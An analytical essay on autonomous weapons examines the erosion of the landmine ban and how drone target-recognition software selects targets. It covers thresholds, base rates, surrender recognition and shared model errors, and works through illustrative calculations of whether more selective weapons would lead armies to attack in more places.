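Delay is part of the explanation. The person who lays a mine is usually far away when a civilian steps on it, perhaps years later. An area-attack drone kills within minutes, at a time and place its users chose, so the result is harder for them to ignore. But this advantage shrinks if the drone sends back no video and nobody goes to look.

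The crudeness of mines eventually helped restrain their use, through a treaty. Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where states now discuss autonomous weapons, had produced only modest limits because every state had to agree. Campaigners and a group of willing governments worked outside that forum, and 122 countries signed a complete ban in Ottawa in December 1997. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have since finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. The United States, China and Russia never joined, but for years even the major holdouts largely avoided using anti-personnel mines. This is good evidence that a weapon's inability to spare civilians can make it shameful to use, though in this case it took a campaign and a treaty.

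That restraint has weakened since Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, where it has used mines extensively. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal from the treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* describes this as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it would suspend its obligations until the war ends. Human Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) points out that the treaty does not allow this. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) reports that Finland is moving to restart domestic production and build a million mines.

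The mine ban still binds 162 countries, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined recently. A country that stockpiles mines may never lay them, and a government that plans to defend its own territory has strong reasons to mark any mines it lays and keep its citizens away from them.

*Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), examines why Finland gave up mines and then brought them back. It points to political changes in Finland and the United States, to Finland's population and economy, and above all to new assessments of how Russia fights, based on the war in Ukraine. None of these factors involves mines becoming better at sparing civilians. Finland knew how crude the weapon was when it joined the ban and when it left, and the main change was that it feared an invasion more. The same fear could lead a government to accept area-attack drones.

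## Selecting targets by what they look like

In a selective attack, unlike an area attack, software helps sort the targets, and it works almost entirely from appearance. Appearance is usually enough to find a tank, but it helps much less in deciding whether a particular person is a lawful target.

### From image to strike

Suppose a drone is meant to strike only tanks. Its camera produces a stream of images, each a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. Detection software searches the grid for patches that look like objects and draws a box around each one. It gives each box a label from a fixed list, such as "tank", "lorry" or "person", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The score reflects how closely the patch resembles the examples of that label in the training images. If the label is "tank" and the score is above a set threshold, the drone attacks.

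Before launch, people write the list of labels, collect the training images, mark what is in them and set the threshold.

A score of 0.9 may mean roughly a 90% chance that the object is a tank if the drone encounters the same mix of objects as in the training images, in similar light. Otherwise, the actual chance could be far from 90%.

What a detector can distinguish also depends on its list of labels. *Federated Learning for Object Detection* (2026), a study of how drones can improve a shared detector without pooling their images, uses a public collection of drone photographs with seven classes of military target, including soldiers, tanks and vehicles. A model trained on these photographs is well trained to tell a soldier from a tank or a hedge, but has little training in telling a soldier from a farmer, for whom "soldier" may be the closest label available.

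### Where to set the threshold

A higher threshold makes the drone spare more civilians and miss more soldiers. The figures below are invented, but real detectors have the same trade-off. "Flagged" means the software treats the person as a target.

| Threshold | Soldiers flagged, out of 100 | Civilians flagged, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 20 |
| Medium | 90 | 5 |
| High | 60 | 1 |

No threshold removes both kinds of error, because some civilians look more like the training pictures of soldiers than some soldiers do. Better software would reduce the errors at every threshold in the table, but someone would still have to choose which threshold to use.

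The army chooses how confident the drone must be that something is a target before attacking, and it has an incentive to set this threshold low unless its own troops are nearby. A soldier whom the drone misses may kill someone the next day. If the drone sends back no video, the army may never learn of a false positive, meaning a person or object that the weapon wrongly treats as a target.

The law favours a higher threshold. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I says that in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian, but it doesn't say how much doubt is enough. Whoever sets the threshold has to turn that rule into a number, and that person could easily be an engineer who has never discussed it with a lawyer.

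### From tanks to people

Tanks are the easiest of the common land targets to recognise by appearance. They are large, have a distinctive shape, and are military by nature, so recognising one is nearly enough to show that it is a lawful target. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Sparrow considered the systems of the time well able to tell a tank from civilian cars and lorries.

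Finding vehicles of any kind isn't much harder for the software, but the result is less useful, because a lorry may be carrying ammunition or food. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested publicly available detectors on people and vehicles in a military setting, from the air and from the ground. The study grouped tanks, military trucks, cars and buses into a single "vehicle" class to evaluate models trained on civilian images. That is reasonable for its purpose, but a detector could get a perfect score on this test without being able to tell a bus from a tank.

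People are harder to find than vehicles because they are small and can lie down or hide under trees. Thermal cameras help at night, but they show heat rather than the colours of a uniform, which can make a person harder to identify. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) compares detection in ordinary, thermal and night-time images.

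Ukraine's automatic target recognition has improved quickly. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises research by CSIS, which found that its range had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in the best conditions. The models can identify tanks, artillery, vehicles and infantry. The same research found that using AI to steer small attack drones over the last stretch to the target raised their hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, but this figure doesn't measure how well AI chooses targets.

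None of these figures measures how often a model confuses soldiers with civilians. A model that labels people "infantry" on a front line will usually be right, because nearly everyone there is infantry.

Distinguishing soldiers from civilians is much harder than finding people, because the difference depends partly on what they are doing. Civilians are safe from direct attack "unless and for such time that they take a direct part in hostilities", according to *Targeting people* (2019) by Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons regulation. A man in jeans who is firing a mortar is a lawful target, but he may not be one when he is walking home a week later, though he looks the same. Uniforms aren't a reliable guide either, because army medics wear them and the law protects medics.

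Sparrow suggests that a weapon might identify enemy troops by looking for a warm, human-sized shape next to something that looks like a gun. This rule would find most infantry, but it would also pick out a hunter, a village policeman, and a soldier who has just thrown his rifle down at his feet.

### Recognising surrender

The hardest case is a soldier who has just thrown down his rifle. If he is clearly surrendering, he is *hors de combat*, but his face and uniform are unchanged and he may still be in the same trench.

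Sparrow divides the problem into perception and context. A weapon has to detect what people are doing as well as who they are, for example whether they have dropped their weapons, left cover and raised their hands. In 2015, he thought that the difficulty of perception alone would limit machines in most settings. That part of his argument is weaker now, because software can pick out raised arms in a clear, close image with little trouble, though smoke, distance and a fast-moving camera still make this harder.

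His point about context has held up better. The signals for surrender vary between armies and kinds of unit, so recognising surrender means recognising an intention. According to Sparrow, a surrendering soldier has three intentions: to stop fighting and put himself in the enemy's hands, to have the enemy notice this, and to make it so plain that failing to notice would be negligent. A soldier who waves a shirt from a cellar window has all three, but a model trained on pictures of men with their hands up might detect only a shirt.

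Some surrenders are also fake. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is perfidy, which the law forbids. If a drone spared everyone who raised his hands, soldiers could raise them whenever it arrived and pick up their rifles when it left. Designers could make the software require stronger evidence of surrender, but then it would kill some people who were really surrendering. In the first encounter, a real surrender and a fake one may look the same in the image.

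A drone also can't take prisoners. Sparrow notes that if no troops come to collect soldiers who have surrendered, those soldiers may have the right to rejoin the fight after a reasonable time. The attacker might then begin to see every surrender to a drone as a trick, which would be disastrous for soldiers who sincerely surrender.

Soldiers too badly wounded to fight are protected from attack even if they don't signal surrender. From above, an unconscious soldier in a ditch looks much like one taking cover. Detecting blood or a bandage would not be enough to identify who is protected, because a wounded soldier who keeps shooting remains a lawful target.

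People disagree about how reliably a weapon would have to recognize surrender. Sparrow describes three possible standards: the actual record of human soldiers, the record of soldiers who make every reasonable effort, and near perfection. Anyone who cares only about reducing wrongful deaths should accept the lowest, since a machine that matched real soldiers would do no more harm than they do. Sparrow argues that people who think attackers owe something to each surrendering soldier should ask for at least the middle standard. He doesn't choose between the three, but he thought that even the lowest might not be met for some time.

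He also considers ways around the problem, and most of them would cost the weapon much of its usefulness:

- **Asking a human before each strike.** This would work, but only over a radio link, and the weapon would no longer be autonomous.
- **Attacking only people who are firing.** Someone who is shooting has plainly not surrendered. But soldiers would soon learn to hold their fire when a drone was overhead, which they may lawfully do.
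- **Giving soldiers an electronic surrender beacon.** This could work for ships and tanks. Infantry would lose or break theirs, and militias would probably never have any.
- **Keeping the weapons to certain kinds of fighting.** Tank crews usually surrender by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches, and standing on or beside the vehicle. Software could plausibly learn to recognise this.

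Sparrow prefers the last option, which looks like the most practical one. But it would rule out the use that this debate is mostly about, because he thinks surrender is hardest to recognise when the targets are infantry or irregular fighters in cities and jungle.

### The same detector in two places

Even a detector with known error rates can give very different results in different places. At the medium threshold in the table, the detector flags 90% of soldiers and 5% of civilians. On a stretch of front line with 198 soldiers and 2 civilians, it would flag on average about 178 soldiers and 0.1 civilians, so about one in 1,800 of the people it flags would be a civilian.

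In a village with 20 soldiers and 180 civilians, the same drone would flag 18 soldiers and 9 civilians, so one in three of the people it flagged would be a civilian.

The detector has not changed. The difference comes from the base rate, which is the share of real targets among all the people the weapon may meet. It was 99% on the front line and is 10% in the village. Because this detector is 18 times as likely to flag a soldier as a civilian, it divides the ratio of civilians to soldiers by 18, whatever that ratio was to begin with:

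- On the front line there is 1 civilian for every 99 soldiers, which becomes 1 for every 1,782 among the people flagged.
- In the village there are 9 civilians for every soldier, which becomes 1 for every 2.

To match its front-line result in the village, the detector would have to flag about one civilian in 18,000 instead of one in 20, while still finding 90% of the soldiers. Raising the threshold would fall far short of that. At the high setting in the table, the drone would flag 12 of the village's 20 soldiers and miss the other 8. It would also flag about 2 civilians, who would still make up about 13% of its targets.

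So a test result from one place can badly mislead people somewhere else. A manufacturer could test this drone at the front, report truthfully that more than 99.9% of the people it flagged were soldiers, and sell it to an army fighting in towns.

Error rates are often ambiguous. The Decoder gives a false alarm rate of 1.6% for Zvook, a Ukrainian network that identifies drones by their sound. This could mean that 1.6% of harmless sounds set off an alarm, or that 1.6% of alarms are wrong. In the village, the drone flags 5% of the civilians, but 33% of the people it flags are civilians. A manufacturer could advertise either number as the error rate.

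The drone would still do much less harm in the village than one that attacked everyone, which could kill all 180 civilians. But the example probably makes the detector look better than it would be, because it assumes that the 5% stays the same in both places. A village has teenagers on motorbikes and men in work clothes carrying long tools, and if the training images came from the front, the model was trained on few examples of either.

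### New conditions

Developers can measure errors only on the images they have. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the drone software company Scaleout, describes a winter trial at Karlskoga in Sweden, at 18 degrees below zero, where the company's detection models had difficulty in heavy fog. Scaleout acknowledges that a fixed model reflects the conditions it was trained on, and that Arctic surroundings, camouflage and new kinds of target will make it less accurate over time.

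A model trained on summer footage could miss soldiers in winter and mistake civilians for soldiers. Soldiers put on white oversuits when it snows, and civilians in a country at war often wear army-surplus jackets because they are warm and cheap. Requiring a higher confidence score would not reliably fix this, because a model can give a high score to a wrong label.

Decoys exploit the software's reliance on appearance. An inflatable tank can fool it by looking like a tank. According to The Decoder, Ukrainian developers design their models to detect decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, so software may sometimes spot them better than people do. Usually a decoy only wastes a drone, but it can endanger civilians if someone puts it near their homes.

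Damaged objects cause a different problem, because a burnt-out tank is still shaped like a tank. The people around it may be medics, crew members climbing out with burns, or villagers collecting scrap. Striking the wreck achieves nothing and may kill people whom the law protects.

Such failures are hard to predict by inspecting the models in use in Ukraine, which CSIS describes as black boxes. If most training pictures of soldiers show them at the edge of a wood, the model may partly be responding to the trees, and nobody would notice until it flagged a civilian near trees as a soldier.

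Ukrainian companies partly deal with this by training small models on limited data, so that they can update the models quickly. This reduces how long any one weakness lasts. But developers have to discover a weakness before they can fix it, and they learn nothing from a drone that explodes without sending back video.

### When many drones make the same mistake

When an army puts the same model on a thousand drones, they all share its weaknesses. Suppose each drone has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a civilian as a target, and designers try to protect civilians by requiring two drones to agree before either strikes. If the drones' errors were independent, the chance of both flagging the same civilian would be 0.25%. If they run the same model and look from similar angles, the chance stays close to 5%, because whatever misled the first drone will probably mislead the second.

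Shared errors can sometimes make a mistaken strike less likely. Suppose ten drones pass over a farmer one after another, and each can strike without agreement from the others. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging him and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%. If the drones run identical models and the first doesn't flag him, the rest probably won't either.

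Drones that all run the same model can make as many mistakes on average as drones whose errors are independent, but their mistakes come in clusters. A thousand drones with independent errors would kill a few civilians in many places. If all thousand ran one model, they might kill no civilians for months, which would make them look safer than they are, and then attack everyone in a district where people wear a particular kind of coat.

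Sharing what drones learn spreads both improvements and errors. Scaleout describes a system in which each battalion trains a model on its own data, and the software combines the results into a common model. If one battalion meets a new kind of camouflage, every other battalion gets better at detecting it. But if one battalion's soldiers wrongly label a type of farm trailer as a rocket launcher, other battalions' drones could make the same mistake.

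Manufacturers may also train on the same data. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that Enabled Intelligence plans to train AI for drones on 500,000 hours of footage from the war in Ukraine. That much real footage should remove many errors caused by staged or scarce pictures. However, footage from the front probably shows far more soldiers than civilians, and any company that trains on it will have the same imbalance in its data.

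### Selecting inside a border

Designers can combine the two approaches by letting the drone select targets only inside an area that people have chosen. A test in Sweden in January 2026, which the press reported in September, worked roughly this way. The drone relied on a map drawn by humans, according to the headline of *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026).

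InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the story, describes how a small drone, the ALMA from the arms company BAE Systems, flew over a snowy test range with Scaleout's software on board. It detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had set the mission and its limits, and someone pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by with a working link throughout but did not take over.

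The strike took place during a three-day event in Karlskoga with about 20 technology companies. The organisers did not mention the strike in their press release. Scaleout has described a winter trial there with a different drone and different targets, so it may be describing another flight.

The drone fits the Geneva draft's definition of an autonomous weapon, and the test shows that a small drone can carry out the whole process on board. The test provides very little evidence about false positives, because the organisers controlled what was on the range and one successful strike on an armoured vehicle can't show how often the software would mistake a bus for a target.

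A drone that ranks possible targets will always rank some object first, even over a supermarket car park. It therefore needs a threshold below which it attacks nothing, and a fair test would include flights over places with no lawful target.

Still, combining a border with a filter makes sense because they protect people in different ways. A tight border keeps the base rate high by leaving out the village, and the filter protects some of the civilians who wander in. In the earlier example of an area attack, the expected number of civilians who arrived unseen after the last surveillance flight was 0.06. If the filter flags only 5% of civilians, the expected number attacked falls to 0.003.

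This calculation assumes that the border and the filter fail independently, which they may not. If shelling drives a column of refugees into the area at dusk, the planners' estimate of who is there is wrong, and the software has to classify people with bundles on their backs in poor light. The filter is then likely to be least accurate when the most civilians are in the area.

The border also affects how much it matters that a drone can't recognise surrender. Sparrow distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash" from weapons on a "long leash". A weapon on a tight leash strikes soon after launch and selects from a few targets that a person is already watching. That person can check that nobody is surrendering, as a submarine crew can before firing a torpedo. If the enemy surrenders while the torpedo is in the water, Sparrow considers the result a tragedy but not a war crime.

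A weapon on a long leash searches for a long time and may attack someone whom no person has looked at. Sparrow doubts that a commander can defend this by saying that few people are likely to surrender during the search, because attackers may owe reasonable precautions to each person they are about to kill, and a low average risk doesn't show that anyone took precautions for that person. A drone that selects targets inside a border can be on a long or short leash, depending on how large the area is, how long the search lasts, and whether anyone has just looked at what is there.

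Norway's army has received drones that divide the work between software and operator differently. *The Army has received its first swarm drones*, from the Norwegian defence research institute FFI, describes how an operator could send a swarm to find every enemy target in a large area, then decide what to do about each one. Under heavy jamming, though, an army using this design has to wait for the drones to come back or let them strike without the operator's approval.

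## Why better selection can lead to wider use

In the village example, the selective drone wrongly flags 9 of 180 civilians. It saves the other 171 if the army would otherwise have sent a drone that attacks everyone, but an army with only that kind of drone might never have sent it there, in which case the selective drone kills 9 civilians who would have lived.

In June 2026 the user kevincox argued on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, that drones become much more dangerous once they are selective, because people start to trust the selection and use them where they would never use a weapon that kills everyone. Someone in the thread, which was about New Scientist's article on the Bakhmut test, had asked why a drone that might spare some people should be worse than a bomb that kills everyone.

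The argument has four steps:

1. A weapon that spares most bystanders lets an army attack near them at a cost in lives that it may be willing to accept.
2. Commanders will make such attacks, because enemy soldiers are in villages and on busy roads too. This is a prediction about people, and it could be wrong.
3. Exposure then grows. Exposure means the number of protected people within the weapon's reach, summed over all its uses.
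4. If exposure grows by a larger factor than the risk to each exposed person falls, more people die in total, even though the weapon kills fewer people in any given crowd.

### A worked example

The number of civilians that an army should expect to kill by accident is the product of three quantities:

*expected civilian deaths = uses × civilians exposed per use × chance that the weapon kills an exposed civilian*

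In the invented figures below, an army uses an area weapon 100 times in nearly empty places. It then gets a selective weapon, which it uses in the same places and in 40 others where two civilians are present on average.

| | Uses | Civilians exposed per use | Chance of killing each one | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area weapon | 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Selective weapon, same places | 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
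| Selective weapon, new places | 40 | 2 | 0.05 | 4 |

In the original places, the selective weapon cuts expected deaths by 95%. But the attacks in the new places kill four people, so total deaths are about four times what they were.

The new weapon is one-twentieth as likely to kill each exposed civilian, so total harm rises once exposure grows more than twentyfold. Here exposure grew from 1 to 81. Ten attacks in the new places would have been enough to pass the twentyfold threshold.

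A good enough filter could reduce civilian deaths despite this growth. If the weapon killed only one in 200 exposed civilians, the same 140 attacks would kill about 0.4 civilians, fewer than the area weapon did. That holds only if the army doesn't respond to the better filter by attacking in even more crowded places.

Wider use can raise the total number of civilian deaths even when the commander's trust in the weapon is justified. The commander may, for example, correctly believe that it kills one exposed civilian in 20. Misplaced trust would add to the deaths.

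The table leaves out wounded and surrendering soldiers. Software that recognises civilians does not protect these soldiers, however accurate it is. If one attack in 20 endangers such a soldier, 100 attacks endanger five and 140 endanger seven.

### The commander's limit

Better selection can lead to wider use even when a commander is as careful as before. Suppose he refuses any attack that he expects to kill more than 0.1 civilians, which is an average of one death in every ten attacks at that limit. An area weapon kills everyone present, so he uses it only where he expects at most 0.1 civilians to be present. A selective weapon kills one in 20 of the civilians present, so he can use it where he expects up to 2.

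He can use either weapon where he expects fewer than 0.1 civilians, and the selective one saves lives there. He uses neither where he expects more than 2. All the extra deaths come from the places in between, which he didn't attack before because the area weapon was too indiscriminate.

He never exceeds his limit, but his old attacks were mostly far below it, averaging 0.01 expected deaths, and his 40 new ones are right at it. The average over all 140 attacks is about 0.03. The rule of proportionality would not necessarily stop him, because it applies to each attack separately and sets no limit on the total.

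How much harm follows depends on where the enemy is. Using the selective weapon in the original 100 places prevents 0.95 expected deaths. Ten new attacks with two civilians nearby each would cancel that reduction, but it would take 38 attacks if the average were half a civilian nearby, or 95 if it were 0.2. On a front line with empty villages, few targets lie in the middle range, so the selective weapon would probably save lives, but not many. An article on Just Security, a website about security law, suggests that the law may not require accurate weapons against forces spread over a large area with no civilians.

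The enemy also responds to restraint. If drones stay away from civilians, a mortar crew has a reason to move into a village, which puts more targets in the middle range. Once selective drones arrive, the crew may move out again, which would remove some of the extra exposure.

The weakest part of the decision rule is its fixed limit. Real commanders accept more risk to civilians for a more valuable target, and they may accept less when they have better weapons. The same Just Security article argues that a side with more accurate weapons than its enemy may have a greater responsibility towards civilians. If our commander lowered his limit from 0.1 expected deaths to 0.005, he would use the selective weapon only where he could have used the area weapon, and civilians would get the full benefit of the better filter. But he would give up attacks he used to consider acceptable, and few commanders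 would do that without an order.

Designers could build the limit into the weapon. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, law professors Anderson and Waxman expect responsible states to give early systems hard rules, such as holding fire if the weapon identifies any human within a set distance of the target, unless an operator approves. Such a rule limits exposure directly, but it can't protect a family indoors whom the sensors don't detect. Anderson and Waxman also expect someone to sell a weapon that attacks whatever is shooting and ignores civilians, because such a weapon is much easier to build than a lawful one.

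### New reasons to attack

Better selection can also lead to attacks that nobody had a reason to carry out before. Another participant in the frontpage thread, adampunk, compared selective drones to the neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to kill people with radiation and do less damage to buildings. A general who wants to capture an industrial valley gains little from destroying its factories. He might be more willing to use a bomb that kills the workers and leaves the factories standing.

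The same reasoning applies to selecting among people. A faction can't easily use a large bomb to kill one party's members of parliament if its own members sit in the same chamber. An army can't shell one ethnic group in a mixed town without hitting the others. A drone that recognised faces, or clothes that only one group wears, would remove this obstacle.

Many people would defend some uses of the same ability. Anderson and Waxman suggest that tiny robots with face and voice recognition might have identified Osama bin Laden sooner during the American raid on his compound and helped tell fighters from bystanders. They add that arming such robots might not be a large step.

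Precision weapons have already widened the range of targets worth attacking. Schmitt (2005), in *Precision attack and international humanitarian law*, writes that precision technology made it possible to hit chosen parts of an enemy system for a particular effect. Bales and Mutschler, in *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point*, argue that this technology made strikes on farms and water plants in Yemen worthwhile for Saudi and Emirati forces, who would have considered it a waste to bomb most such targets with unguided weapons.

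The formula covers only the people a weapon kills by accident, so it leaves out deliberate killings of civilians. If the target profile describes a group of civilians, a more accurate weapon will kill more of them.

Removing soldiers from the killing could also remove a source of restraint, because a soldier ordered to shoot villagers may refuse, while a drone will attack them if its target profile includes them. *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023) draws on the history of systematic killing to challenge the view that autonomous weapons would make violence morally better by making it more precise and dispassionate.

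People can kill a chosen group without drones. Wood (2022), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War*, notes that the killers in the Rwandan genocide murdered at least 500,000 people in about 100 days with very simple weapons. Those killers were numerous and lived among their victims. Selective drones would make the most difference to a government or faction that had neither access to its victims nor enough people willing to kill them.

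### The case that selective weapons save lives

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that autonomous weapons could eventually protect civilians better than human soldiers do. His paper *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* begins with how badly people behave in war. Soldiers take revenge for dead friends, learn to see the enemy as less than human, and panic. He thinks it unreasonable to expect all of them to follow the laws of war strictly under such conditions.

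A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is doubtful, while a frightened soldier might shoot first. Robots also feel no anger. Future sensors may work through walls, and software can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. Arkin also hopes that robots can avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. His example is the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots working beside soldiers could also record and report war crimes, which might deter some.

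Arkin thinks there may be a moral imperative to use robots if they can follow the law better than soldiers. He finds it contradictory that Human Rights Watch saw a moral imperative to use precision-guided munitions in cities but called for a ban on autonomous weapons before research could show whether these weapons would protect civilians better. According to Article 36's *War criminality* (2022), some opponents of regulation go further and claim that any prohibition would be morally counterproductive.

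Arkin's point about self-protection applies well to small drones. An army loses very little if a cheap quadcopter flies past a doubtful target and crashes in a field. An army that cared about bystanders could therefore have its drones attack only when they are highly confident of the target, and accept that many drones would be wasted.

But Arkin wanted strict limits. He had tested only a prototype in simulation, expected success "not soon and not easily", and supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. He wanted robots to work alongside soldiers in narrow, well-defined situations. His later examples were clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone, and he also recommended using the robots in high-intensity wars between states. Most of these limits would keep civilians' exposure low, although rooms in a city often have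 families in them. The argument that better selection can lead to wider use is mainly a warning about armies that adopt the robots and drop the limits.

Critics of autonomous weapons accept part of this case too. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow argues that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged, although he still finds something wrong with such targeting.

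The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a paper for the talks in Geneva, makes a broader case. It lists five ways that autonomy could protect civilians:

- munitions that destroy or disarm themselves
- software that makes commanders more aware of nearby civilians, for example by analysing surveillance video
- better estimates of the damage an attack will do
- automatic identification, tracking, selection and engagement of targets
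- robots and defensive weapons that give soldiers more time before they have to shoot back

In *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020), the United States repeated the list of benefits and proposed that the Geneva group start cataloguing examples. Several of these benefits don't require a drone that selects its own victims. For example, software that spots a family in surveillance video could also help a commander choose the borders of an area attack.

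The fourth item directly supports selective weapons, and the American argument for it is stronger than a claim about filters alone, because a more accurate weapon can reduce all three quantities in the formula. The army needs fewer attacks because fewer of them miss. In Vietnam, American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties over seven years against the Thanh Hoa bridge before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. The army can also use a smaller warhead, which puts fewer bystanders within reach of the explosion, and the weapon is less likely to hit the wrong object.

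However, the target in the bridge example is fixed, because American commanders wanted to destroy the bridge whichever bombs they had. The paper's last section, on "entirely new capabilities", notes that people often apply technology in ways unlike anything before, but it mentions only new capabilities that would reduce the risk to civilians. Attacks in places that commanders used to avoid would also be a new application.

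Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms company Anduril, said in an interview in CBS News' *Tech billionaire Palmer Luckey wants to remake the U.S. military* that nobody gains the moral high ground by making a landmine that can't distinguish a bus full of schoolchildren from Russian armour. He sees the choice as "between smart weapons and dumb weapons", and doesn't consider having no weapons an option. In a talk reported in Defence Connect's *No moral high ground in losing autonomous systems war, says Luckey*, he called refusing technology that could lead to better results an "abdication of responsibility".

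Luckey's argument can be right even though he sells autonomous weapons. If an army is going to mine a particular road anyway, a mine that spares school buses is better than one that doesn't.

Mines that can recognise tanks may change which roads an army mines. Ordinary anti-tank mines make a road unusable for all heavy vehicles, so an army has a reason to keep them off roads that it or the residents need. With mines that recognise tanks, it could mine those roads and still leave them open to other traffic. Suppose it lays 100 such mines, 20 civilian vehicles pass each one every day, and each mine mistakes one civilian vehicle in 10,000 for a tank. Even at this low error rate, the mines would blow up a civilian vehicle about every five days.

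Luckey also says people should judge these technologies problem by problem. That is sensible if they consider both how the new mine compares with the old one and where an army would use it.

### Hostages and body armour

Critics make a similar argument about starting wars. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites studies suggesting that countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can rely on autonomous systems instead of human troops. Anderson and Waxman argue that this is not a reason to give up such weapons. In their view, people who would deny civilians the protection of more precise weapons because leaders might otherwise go to war too often are in effect holding those civilians hostage.

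This reply is convincing when an attack will happen anyway. If an army is about to shell a village, a family living there has a strong claim that the army should use the most selective weapon available. But the reply doesn't work for the civilians in the 40 new places, because nobody would have attacked them without the selective weapon. In the example, withholding the weapon causes 0.95 more expected deaths in the original places and prevents 4 in the new ones.

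Anderson and Waxman also point out that more force is sometimes better, for instance to stop aggression or atrocities. In the example, the 40 new attacks presumably achieve something. If five of them each destroyed a mortar that would have killed one civilian in a nearby town, the new attacks would have saved more civilians than they killed. Wood goes further and welcomes some wars that autonomous weapons would make more likely. He thinks governments that won't risk their own soldiers to stop a genocide might send machines.

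Wood also replies that the objection would count equally against body armour and field medicine, which make war less dangerous for those who fight it and which almost nobody wants to ban. The comparison is fair for the argument about starting wars, but weaker for the argument about where armies attack. A soldier who takes more risks because he has body armour bears much of the extra danger himself. When a selective drone lets a commander attack more targets, the villagers bear the extra risk.

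Wood also doubts that most countries stay out of wars because they fear losing soldiers. The United States could attack many small Caribbean states at almost no risk to its troops, but it doesn't. Russia has continued its war in Ukraine despite enormous losses. He concludes that lower casualties would change fewer decisions about going to war than critics think.

More selective weapons would change the behaviour of commanders who care about civilians but will accept some deaths. A commander who doesn't care about civilians already attacks villages with whatever he has, and one who would accept no risk to them stays away with either weapon. Most armies that try to follow the law probably fall between these extremes, so the more scrupulous armies could increase civilians' exposure to attack the most.

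### Replacing worse attacks or adding new ones

The 40 extra attacks in the worked example kill four civilians. Whether that is a loss or a gain depends on what would have happened in those places otherwise:

| What the army would have done in the 40 places | Deaths without the selective weapon | Deaths with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 4 |
| Shelling that kills half of the civilians exposed | 40 | 4 |
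| Attacks by piloted drones that kill one exposed civilian in 50 | 1.6 | 4 |

Most of the disagreement is about which row is closest to reality. The American paper and Luckey compare the selective weapon with a cruder attack on the same target, and Arkin compares it with a fallible soldier doing the same job. Another participant in the frontpage thread, oneshtein, considers autonomous drones safer for non-combatants than mines, shells and guided bombs. In each comparison, the selective weapon replaces an attack that would have happened anyway. The wider-use argument depends on attacks that nobody would otherwise have made, so both sides could agree on every fact about the weapon and still disagree about whether it saves lives.

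Armies will probably do some of both. If the old attacks were destructive enough, replacing even a few of them can reduce civilian deaths overall. Suppose the army would have shelled only 4 of the 40 places and left the other 36 alone. Counting the area attacks in the original 100 places, it would have killed about 5 civilians without the selective weapon, compared with 4 with it. If shelling killed only one exposed civilian in ten, the selective weapon would reduce civilian deaths only if the army would otherwise have shelled at least 16 of the 40 places.

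Selective drones can also make things worse if they replace pilots who have a clear video link, as the last row of the table shows. Such a pilot may notice a child whom the software would flag as a soldier. When jamming has already cut the pilots' links, though, the alternative to selective drones may be artillery.

Replacing shelling with selective attacks can lead to more attacks over time, even if each one kills fewer civilians. In the example, a selective attack is a tenth as likely as shelling to kill each exposed civilian. An army that went from shelling 40 villages to making 400 selective attacks on similar ones would cause the same 40 deaths. Such an increase is easier to imagine with cheap drones than with expensive missiles.

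Nobody can observe what a commander would have done without the weapon, but patterns of attack would offer clues. If shelling of villages fell as drone attacks on them increased, the drones would probably be replacing shells. If the shelling continued while drones began to strike villages that the artillery had left alone, the drone attacks would look more like additions. Records of rejected attacks would be better evidence. If an army had repeatedly turned down a target because of the civilians around it, and then struck it soon after the selective weapon arrived, that attack very likely would not have happened without the weapon.

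## What precision weapons show about wider use

Armies have switched to more selective weapons before. Over the past fifty years, guided bombs have replaced much unguided bombing, and piloted drones have let crews watch a target for hours before striking it. People chose the targets in both cases, so these weapons are poor evidence of how well software selects targets, but better evidence of what commanders do with a weapon they expect to spare bystanders.

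### Accurate strikes on the wrong target

Schmitt distinguishes accuracy from precision. Accuracy is the ability to hit the aim point, measured by the radius of the circle in which half of the weapons land. Precision also includes finding and identifying the right target and checking the result afterwards. During the war in Afghanistan, American aircraft twice bombed Red Cross warehouses. The bombs landed where the crews had aimed them, but Coalition forces had misidentified the buildings and then communicated poorly.

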